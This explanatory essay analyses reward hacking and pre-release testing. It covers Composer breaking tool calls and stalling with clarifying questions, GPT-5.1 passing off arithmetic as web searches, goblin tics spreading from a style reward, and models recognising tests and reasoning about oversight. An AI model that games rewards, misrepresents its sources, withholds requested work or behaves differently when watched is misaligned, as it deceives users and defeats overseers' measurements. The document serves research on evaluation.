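The break-even point of one half depends on how the training method uses the rewards. Many methods subtract an average reward first, so a discarded session in effect counts as an average one. If the average covers all users' sessions and 80% of them succeed, the model gains by breaking the call on every task where its chance of success is below 80%. Discarding those sessions then raises the average, so the model gains by breaking the call on still more tasks. But if the average covers only attempts at the same task, a valid attempt scores zero on average, the same as a discarded one, and the hack gains nothing. Cursor compares several attempts at the same task in simulated training.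 It cannot do so with real users, because each request produces only one attempt, so real-time training is probably more exposed to this hack.

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls in training as negative examples. Scoring inaction at zero is sometimes reasonable. Cursor does it deliberately in Tab's reward because a programmer who sees no autocomplete suggestion loses very little, whereas inaction from Composer leaves users without the work they asked for.

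Penalising a whole session for a bad tool call also works less well as sessions get longer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that one error among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward. The model came out on 18 May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). During training, Cursor corrected mistakes where they occurred by inserting a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, which made the model less likely to choose a tool that didn't exist. It then trained the model to give similar probabilities at that step without the hint.

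### Clarifying questions

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. A bad edit could lower the reward, but asking a question could not, because it left no code to penalise. Composer began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, and it edited code less and less often. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

If a good edit scores +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, asking has a higher expected score than editing whenever the chance of a good edit is below one half, by the same arithmetic as for broken calls. The problem is harder to fix here because some questions are useful. A user who writes "fix the login page" could have several faults in mind, and asking which one raises the chance of a good edit. If the request is clear but the work is difficult, a question only delays it.

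A fixed penalty for every question would not separate these cases. With a penalty of 0.4, the model would ask when its chance of a good edit was below 30% instead of 50%, whether the request was vague or just hard. A better reward would have to reflect whether the answer helped. Jackson and colleagues do not give the details of their fix. They say only that a quirk in the reward function kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing, and that editing rates would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not changed the reward.

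It is also unclear whether the tests before each release should have caught this. A test that compares each version with the one before can miss a slow decline. If every release reduced the editing rate by 0.5%, thirty releases would reduce it by 14%, and at one release every five hours that takes about six days. Some tests may even reward the fault. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes an evaluation of "eager editing", which checks that the model leaves code alone when a user has only asked a question. A model that had almost stopped editing would do very well on it. (Cursor also tests how Composer handles ambiguous requests, which seems more likely to reveal the problem.)

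The A/B results have a similar weakness. If a model edits only when the job is easy, a larger share of its edits will probably survive. Users may have less reason to send an angry message after a polite question, and a question usually takes less time to produce than an edit. So all three published measures could improve while the model did less work. There is no evidence that Cursor's gains arose this way, but the company could have made them more convincing by reporting how often each version edited code.

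### Shortcuts in simulated tasks

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit a flaw anywhere in the system that collects reactions and converts them into rewards. But they argue that a hack is "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack serves as a kind of bug report.

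Composer has found shortcuts in simulations. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to write it again. Tests of that feature determine the reward. In at least one case, the model reconstructed part of the deleted code from traces left in the environment. The tests cannot distinguish recovered code from code the model worked out. Cursor found such cases using AI agents that monitored the training.

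Composer 2 also picked up odd habits in simulated training. It left long reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor responded to habits like these by adding rewards. The habits may not have been reward hacks, since the technical report does not say that they raised the score.

Cassano said that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then tries tricks it has learned will earn reward in the simulation. This is one reason Cursor makes its simulations as realistic as it can. Cassano gave no figures for how often this happens.

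Better evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software bugs. The original developers had already fixed these bugs, and their fixes were often available online or in the project's history. Naman Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 74.7% under the usual conditions and 54.0% after Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access. That was the largest drop on this benchmark among the models Cursor tested, and the company deserves credit for publishing it. Because the drop measures the combined effect of the restrictions, it may reflect the loss of some legitimate internet use as well as of copied fixes.

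This supports Cursor's argument about real users. A programmer who asks for a new feature usually has no finished version of it for the model to find, so some shortcuts available in simulations don't exist in real work.

Even the private tests used before a release can lose their value. CursorBench is made up of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, and the technical report says it completely avoids contamination, meaning that its material does not appear in training data. But Cursor later trained another model, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor by the time the model was released in July. A footnote to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* explains that the model had an advantage on CursorBench because an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase had accidentally entered the training data. The company says the size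 of the effect is unclear, and it left CursorBench out of the published comparison.

### What users do not check

Both hacks that Cursor described arose in training on real users' reactions. The model was not penalized for broken tool calls because Cursor discarded those sessions, or for clarifying questions because they gave users no edit to reject. Monitoring caught the second hack, but Jackson and colleagues do not say how they found the first. Users may well have been annoyed in both cases, but their annoyance could correct the model only if it affected the reward or someone at Cursor learned of it.

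Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it leads "by definition" to a better model. That is correct, but Cursor's reward is also a proxy, so training on real users' reactions helps only to the extent that the recorded reactions accurately measure the quality of the work.

One reason to doubt this is that users may accept code they haven't checked. Composer typically receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a faulty edit can survive that long if nobody reads it carefully. Suppose an edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user removes it. If users catch and remove a certain kind of faulty edit 20% of the time, its average score is 0.6. If they remove a correct but unfamiliar-looking edit 30% of the time, its average score is only 0.4. Training would then favour the faulty edit, and the rewards would give no sign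 of the problem.

A programmer who runs the assistant's code will soon find out if it crashes, whereas many of ChatGPT's users liked GPT-4o's flattery. Cursor's claim is therefore most plausible for faults that show up quickly. It is much weaker for a security hole or a calculation that goes wrong only on unusual inputs, because the feedback from that session may have gone into training weeks before anyone notices the fault.

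Cursor expects Composer to work in the background for hours, with users returning less often. Jackson and colleagues think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That may be true when a feature plainly works or doesn't, but a complete result also has more code to read. CursorBench tasks already involve a median of 181 changed lines, and a busy user may well test the feature once and never look at the code.

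Cursor could test its claim by asking experienced programmers to review a random sample of edits that users had kept. It could also check a month later how many of those edits had needed repair. If few were faulty, that would be good evidence that users are hard to fool. The persistence figure from the A/B test cannot provide that evidence, because it counts an unnoticed fault as a success.

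## Goblins in ChatGPT: a style reward that spread

In late 2025 OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in answers that had nothing to do with them. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "ovens are filthy little goblins". The habit grew over several releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traced it to a reward for making one optional ChatGPT personality more playful. Few of ChatGPT's answers came from that personality, but the creatures turned up in other answers too.

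### How OpenAI found the cause

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can still be rare after such a rise, and OpenAI did not find the figures especially alarming. There had also been no collapse in evaluation scores or jump in training metrics.

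With GPT-5.4 the creatures became even more common, and this time OpenAI broke down its production traffic by personality. ChatGPT users can choose a personality, and each one has its own system prompt. The prompt for "Nerdy" described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and called for "playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

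That breakdown showed where the habit occurred, but not what caused it. OpenAI argues that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. That is fair, but a prompt that asks for playful language might bring out creature metaphors in any model, however it was trained. The investigators suspected the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions, because the mentions seemed to increase from release to release. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to search answers that models had generated during reinforcement learning, and compared how the various rewards had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers to the same task containing neither word.

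Comparing answers to the same task matters because questions about fantasy games produce more goblins than questions about tax, and they might also earn higher scores for unrelated reasons. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately because, in 76.2% of the datasets audited, it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. OpenAI has not published how much higher the scores were. The comparison does not show whether the word itself earned the extra score, because an answer with a goblin in it may be more playful throughout. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the answer again would have answered that question, but OpenAI reports no such test.

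OpenAI has not explained why the reward favoured creatures, and it concedes that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist (2026), a linguistics blog, found goblins and gremlins in old chats that seem to go back to GPT-4o, and Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users had noticed them for at least a year. The Nerdy reward most likely amplified an existing habit.

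A vague reward leaves a lot of room for such accidents. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy project in which a small model scored its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Zhong trained it 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and every run ended up somewhat different. One version wrote like a Party loyalist, another wrote hyphenated word salad, and a third wrote that its draft deserved full marks. OpenAI's reward was presumably much more specific, but "playful" still covers many ways of writing.

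### From one personality to the others

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked mentions during training, both with and without the prompt, to find out whether the habit was spreading anyway. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The habit could spread because the same weights produce every personality, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt also changes, to some degree, what the model writes after others.

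In released models, the increase varied more between personalities. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI's data showed that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 the use of "goblin" rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, but fell under Efficient and Professional. These changes are far from "nearly the same" proportion, though they do not strictly contradict that finding, because one comparison follows samples during training and the other compares finished products. Judging by the released models, the habit seems to have spread mainly to styles resembling Nerdy.

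Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in two small open models. They trained a model on answers that included the word "Goblin" whatever the question, with the same system prompt attached to every example, then measured how often it used the word under that prompt and under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", one of the models used the word in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under the others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

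A habit learned under a special prompt spreads much more easily if creature words are already in the model's general training. When the researchers trained a model on goblins first without any special prompt, and only then under other prompts, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. The 63.5-point gap alone would suggest that a habit learned under the Nerdy prompt should have stayed there.

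OpenAI describes a loop that would put them there:

1. A reward favours playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. Training makes such answers more likely, so the word appears in more of the model's outputs.
4. Developers reuse some of those outputs as examples in supervised fine-tuning, a form of training in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given.
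5. The model becomes still more comfortable with the word.

The fourth step lets the habit spread to answers where the reward never applied. During reinforcement learning, a goblin in an ordinary answer earns nothing from the Nerdy reward, but supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy every example, with no information about why a developer chose it. If developers keep the highest-scoring outputs, those examples will contain a disproportionate amount of whatever the reward happened to favour. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

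OpenAI has not published how much of the spread came from reused outputs and how much came directly from the shared weights. Zhao and colleagues' goblin experiments used only imitation, so they don't show how much each contributed. In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a small model for code that passed an exploitable test, always under the same system prompt. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. A rewarded habit can therefore spread beyond the prompt it was trained under without any reuse of outputs.

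### Why the habit outlasted the reward

Creature mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. This required no change to the model, because users could no longer select the prompt that led to most of the goblin mentions. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

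Removing a reward stops a habit from growing but does not reverse it. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a goblin, and goblin answers score 0.1 higher than the others. Under the multiplication rule from the worked example in the first section, about 5% of answers contain a goblin after 40 rounds. If the developer then removes the reward, both kinds of answer score the same, and the share stays at 5%. To lower it, the developer has to penalise the word or train the model on answers without it. If the developer has already trained the next model on goblin answers, that model picks up the habit without ever receiving the reward.

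Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. According to The Decoder, the model was never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo notes that the instruction appeared twice. The instruction became public when OpenAI posted the prompt on GitHub, a few days before the company explained it.

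An instruction of this kind leaves the tendency in the weights, so it may only partly work, which is good enough for goblins in a coding tool. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, then prompted it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2%, whereas the model before that training accepted none.

### Reward hacking or a badly aimed reward

OpenAI attributes the episode to a mistake in the reward, saying that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", and does not call it reward hacking. There are good reasons for this description. The prompt called for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness, and a goblin metaphor is a reasonable attempt at both. OpenAI thought a single "little goblin" could be charming. If readers of Nerdy answers would have agreed with the scores, the grader was accurate and OpenAI had asked for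 something it did not want so much of.

The forum post *The goblins are the paperclips* calls the episode specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. The reward was a proxy for a whole personality, including a passion for truth and critical thinking, and using a stock noun is an easy way to score well on it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) similarly counts repeated phrases as reward hacking when a model uses them because its judge is insensitive to repetition. In its experiments, a small model's repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after training directly on a reward of this general kind, and stray symbols began appearing in its stories.

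The disagreement is largely about repetition. A goblin in one answer may be playful, but the same creature in conversation after conversation is not. A grader that scores one answer at a time can't detect the repetition, so every score could be right while the overall result is tiresome. It seems fair to call what happened under the Nerdy prompt a mild case of reward hacking, because the score kept favouring the word "goblin" after it had stopped serving the personality. The term fits the other personalities poorly, because goblins earned nothing from the Nerdy reward there and were a side effect of training elsewhere.

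What the problem is called affects how to fix it. If the grader overrated creature words even in single answers, OpenAI needed a better grader. If the grader scored each answer correctly, a better grader of single answers would not have helped, and OpenAI needed a measure that covers many answers at once, such as how often a phrase recurs. The company could find out which was true by asking people to rate Nerdy answers with and without creatures, with some people reading a single answer and others reading twenty in a row. It has published no such comparison, and it removed the reward altogether, so it did not have to settle the question.

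### Habits that nobody counts

OpenAI found the goblins because users complained about something else and one researcher happened to remember two odd words. *The goblins are the paperclips* points out that the habit was also unusually easy to find, because a text search can pick up a noun. Other rewarded habits might change how often a model calls its tools, how it formats answers, how well its confidence matches its accuracy or how it reads an ambiguous question. GPT-5.1 had one of these too, using a web tool as a calculator. According to the post, rewarded habits probably spread beyond the setting where they were rewarded far more often than the visible cases suggest. That is plausible, but nobody has the data to confirm it.

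Even people who knew which word to look for had trouble finding it from outside OpenAI. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post written before OpenAI's explanation appeared, describes about an hour of tests on five GPT models. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" ten times out of ten. Asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned a goblin. Ten tries are too few to detect a rare habit, because if a word appears in one answer in 100, ten answers will miss it about 90% of the time. Short factual questions also leave little room for metaphors. The post took the results as evidence that training on human feedback was not the cause and leaned towards a quirk of coding personas, but a later note on the page says that a guess that feedback was to blame had been closer to the truth. Arena, a site where people compare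 models, could see the trend clearly in its own traffic.

A developer with access to production traffic could compare the frequency of every word between one release and the next, instead of checking a list of suspect words. This would probably have flagged "goblin" without the researcher's request, but it would also flag many innocent changes. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as an expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", so somebody has to read a word such as "frog" in context to tell whether it is a tic or a legitimate use.

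Word counts would also miss the changes that matter most. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks, and they affirmed more false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness. Yet they scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks, so a company that rewarded warmth and checked only those benchmarks would have missed these problems.

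Developers can partly protect against such spread without knowing the habit in advance. Zhao and colleagues added a training penalty for changes from the model's original answers under its default prompt. In the goblin experiment, this reduced the word's appearance under prompts not used in training from 39.4% of answers to 4.5%, though it still appeared in 61.0% under the training prompt. In the coding experiment, the penalty cut cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried and kept most of the gain in accuracy, even though nothing in the training process identified the cheat. Both experiments used small models, each with one deliberately planted weakness. A company that wants its model's default personality to improve during training would also have to decide which changes to penalise.

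## A fake web search in GPT-5.1, and testing on real conversations

GPT-5.1, the model in which OpenAI first measured the goblins, also had a habit of using its web browsing tool to do arithmetic and then behaving as if it had searched the web. This misled users about where its answers came from. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking. OpenAI now cites the case to support a different way of testing models before release, in which the new model replies to a large random sample of real users' messages.

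### Arithmetic presented as research

Suppose a user asks how much a family of four spends on food in a year. The model enters 4 × 3,000 into the browser tool, gets 12,000 and presents the figure as something it found online. The multiplication is correct, but the 3,000 has no source. The user has little reason to check the total because the reply looks researched.

Using the web tool is a proxy measure for looking something up. Suppose training gives a small bonus for looking things up, because researched answers tend to be more reliable, but a bug gives the bonus for any use of the tool. Using the tool to do a sum then earns as much as a search, takes less work and can't turn up a page that contradicts the answer. On questions the model usually gets right anyway, a real search would add almost nothing to the score. A bug like this would explain what GPT-5.1 did, but Williams and colleagues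 do not discuss the cause. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". That name suggests that a sum also helps because it returns no pages for the model to cite.

Calculator hacking was common in GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a higher rate for it than for any other misaligned behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), automatic monitors found deception in 7.7% of GPT-5.1's production traffic and 1.6% of GPT-5.2's. All the figures are for the "Thinking" versions of these models, which reason at length before answering. The monitors counted reward hacking as deception, so a fall in calculator hacking probably explains much of the drop, but the card does not give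 separate figures for each kind of deception.

Some of OpenAI's conventional tests moved in the opposite direction. One set asks about images that the testers have removed, to see whether the model invents an answer. On the version with strict output requirements, the deception rate rose from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 to 88.8% for GPT-5.2. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, it rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. (Part of the first rise came from prompts that demanded, for example, only an integer, which left no room to mention the missing image.)

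Tests like these show how a model behaves in a difficult situation, but not how often users put it in one. Each test also looks only for a fault that someone has already thought of. For example, a test with missing images won't reveal that a model presents arithmetic as web searches.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI's alternative, deployment simulation, starts from conversations that users have already had. For GPT-5.4, whose predecessor was GPT-5.2, it worked as follows:

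1. The researchers drew a random sample of user messages from GPT-5.2's conversations. They kept each conversation up to the chosen message and deleted everything after it, including GPT-5.2's reply.
2. GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply in a setting that imitated ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searched the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI was not yet tracking.
4. The researchers froze a set of grading instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour. Automatic graders counted how often each occurred, and those rates became the forecast.
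5. After release, the same graders counted the same behaviours in GPT-5.4's real conversations.

Because the sample is random, the simulated rate serves as the forecast for real use. If 20 in 100,000 simulated replies falsely claim that the model is working in the background, the forecast is 20 in 100,000 real replies. The rate from a test made of difficult prompts can't be used as a forecast, because users rarely send such prompts.

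The method simulates only one reply in each conversation. In real use, the user would react to that reply, and the conversation might go differently. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but the forecasts did not meaningfully improve.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover disallowed content and sensitive conversations, such as harassment, self-harm and emotional reliance. The other nine mostly concern honesty and include fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking.

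### Whose conversations OpenAI could use

For the main study, OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, its own employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API through which other companies' software uses the models. It also left out conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons. Software removed account identifiers and identifying details before the evaluations, and the researchers published only aggregate rates and comparisons.

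The forecasts are therefore a poor guide to how the models behave for businesses or for people who refuse to share their data, because these users may well ask about different things. Removing personal details can also distort the measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent increase in fabricated facts, but suggests that the removal may have led graders to see fabrication where there was none.

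Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the study on the same data. As a partial substitute, the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that volunteers agreed to publish in return for free access to ChatGPT. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a companion post, OpenAI cautions that voluntarily shared chats may not represent sensitive uses, and that people now use AI differently. An outside auditor could still use WildChat to compare different companies' models, though nobody has shown that it predicts equally well for models from companies other than OpenAI.

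### What the graders do and what people do

Automated systems do almost all the reading. The candidate model writes the replies, an automated pipeline searches them for new problems, and GPT-5 Thinking labels the last reply in each conversation for each category. For the categories that concern honesty, it also reads the candidate's chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. People choose the categories, the grading instructions and the rules for judging the forecast, and they decide whether to release the model. Williams and colleagues do not describe anyone reading a random sample of the replies.

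An accurate forecast doesn't show that the graders are accurate, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the "real" rate. Suppose a grader catches only 60% of lies about tools, and 50 replies in 100,000 contain one. It will count about 30 in both the simulation and production, so the forecast will match the "real" rate even though both are too low. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, which is some reason to trust them, but agreement between the two counts adds nothing to that evidence.

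People read some transcripts of coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A monitor rates the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review the transcripts it rates 3 or 4, according to the GPT-5.5 card. OpenAI tested how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour by removing a known category from its instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 examples in that category at 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at 3 or higher. Under that review process, people would probably miss most of the serious cases of a new kind. OpenAI says it is developing further stages that would escalate unusual cases with lower ratings.

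### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's older test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared it with deployment simulation on nine categories of disallowed content for each of three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In 13 of the 27 cases, the rate of disallowed content in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those 13, and the older test did so in 7. Across all 27 cases, deployment simulation was right in 20 and the older test in 16.

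Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism. No model failed any of its extremism prompts, so the test could not detect a change, while the production rate varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. With extremism excluded, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the older test in 7, which is a much smaller lead based on very few cases. But the extremism result also illustrates a real advantage of the new method, since a small set of prompts can easily miss a rare failure.

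Forecasts of the rates themselves had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was therefore about 15 or about 7. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
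| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation had predicted almost exactly that, which is impressive. But it had also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose.

A much cheaper forecast is to assume that nothing will change and reuse the previous model's rates. Before looking at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues committed to testing whether deployment simulation would do better than this. For each category they computed

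loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)],

where p is the forecast rate and q is the rate found in production. The loss is smallest when the two are equal. Deployment simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the test gave no evidence of an overall gain.

A few common behaviours largely determine that average. The simulation does much better than the other method on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts, and these differences almost exactly cancel. Most of its remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking. A different set of behaviours could have reversed the result, so the average is weak evidence either way.

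Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered more. It came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, a developer cannot know before release which rates will change, and sorting categories by the outcome favours the simulation in the first group, because the no-change forecast is off by at least a factor of 1.5 for every category there. A better argument for the simulation is that the no-change forecast can never predict an increase and cannot be made for a new behaviour, which has no previous rate.

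The GPT-5.4 forecast was not made entirely before release. The researchers registered a first set of predictions on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Those predictions were blind, but OpenAI could not have used them to decide on the launch. (The revision did not help everywhere. The GPT-5.4 system card had forecast that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000. The revised forecast was 36.5, and the graders later counted 63.4.)

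The comparison with Challenging Prompts also became less favourable to the simulation. With the April forecasts, the simulation's rate estimates were better than the older test's in 8 of 9 categories. The researchers then found and corrected an error in the older test's estimates, which reduced the number to 6 of 9. They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should no longer count as confirmation of their hypothesis.

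### The hack the simulation missed

The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecast was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate in production was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled.

A forecast can fail because users start asking for different things or because the simulated setting differs from the real one. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer openings taken from its own conversations after release. Because these openings reflected what users asked after release, any remaining gap between the simulated and production rates came from the setting, which accounted for most of the large errors. The researchers calculate that with a perfect imitation of ChatGPT, the largest error in any category would have been a factor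 of about 2.5.

They suspect the main fault was in the software that produced the simulated replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. OpenAI says it has fixed this. The explanation fits calculator hacking well because the hack is a way of using a tool, so small differences in how the tool works could make the model more or less likely to use the hack.

OpenAI used its simulated rates for GPT-5.4 mainly to check whether the model had become worse. The GPT-5.4 system card concluded that the release was unlikely to bring very significant increases in misbehaviour. Calculator hacking was still rare after release, at one reply in about 2,800, and OpenAI may not regard the increase as very significant. But the check failed for this behaviour, because it predicted a steep fall and the rate rose threefold.

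The claim that deployment simulation would have caught the original hack in GPT-5.1 is retrospective, because the researchers already knew about the hack when they ran their audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 release and found it. (In one line of its summary, OpenAI describes the method as "able to surface calculator hacking before release", but elsewhere it writes that the method "would have surfaced" the hack.) The test was also fairly easy, since no other misaligned behaviour in the study was as common. An audit can find a common behaviour by recognising some examples in the sample, so the method could find the hack in GPT-5.1 and still misjudge its rate in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence, based on a single behaviour.

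The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The researchers took this as support for their prediction that no new kind would occur in more than about 3 replies in 100,000. That conclusion assumes that the audit catches every behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample. The audit also looked only for misalignment, so it was not designed to notice a harmless verbal habit like the goblins, which spread during the same months. OpenAI says that the method cannot measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A new model with new abilities may also attract requests that do not appear in old conversations.

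### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

A test of conduct is only useful if the model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can break that link. Suppose a model recognises a share s of the cases in a test. It misbehaves at rate t when it recognises a test and at rate u when it does not. The test then measures

s × t + (1 − s) × u.

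Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 2% of the time otherwise. A test it recognises in 99% of cases will show a misbehaviour rate of 0.02%, while a test it recognises in 5% of cases will show 1.9%. The first test makes the same model look almost a hundred times safer. OpenAI says on its alignment research blog that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

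Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real traffic or a test. They also used automatic monitors to search the model's original reasoning, both for statements that it was being tested for alignment and for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about how it was being overseen.

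| Source of the transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (software bugs) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

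In every conventional test, including two private ones that the table omits, the copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. Keeping a test private did not stop the copy from recognising it. The copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

The first column measures whether GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked, not whether it was thinking about this while working. In the mathematics test, it could identify almost every transcript as a test, but its own reasoning rarely mentioned oversight. Recognising a test matters little in mathematics, because the model still has to solve the problems. The figures for scheming and reward hacking are more worrying, because those tests measure what a model chooses to do, and GPT-5.2 often reasoned about oversight while deciding. The monitors also judged that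 such reasoning affected its decisions more often in those tests than in simulated conversations.

Even if a model rarely says it is being tested, that is not reassuring by itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes another AI model, makes a similar comparison between tests and real traffic, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The result also depends on how researchers ask the model. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of models' ability to recognise tests, built from 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, selects its questions separately for each model and combines the answers to several.

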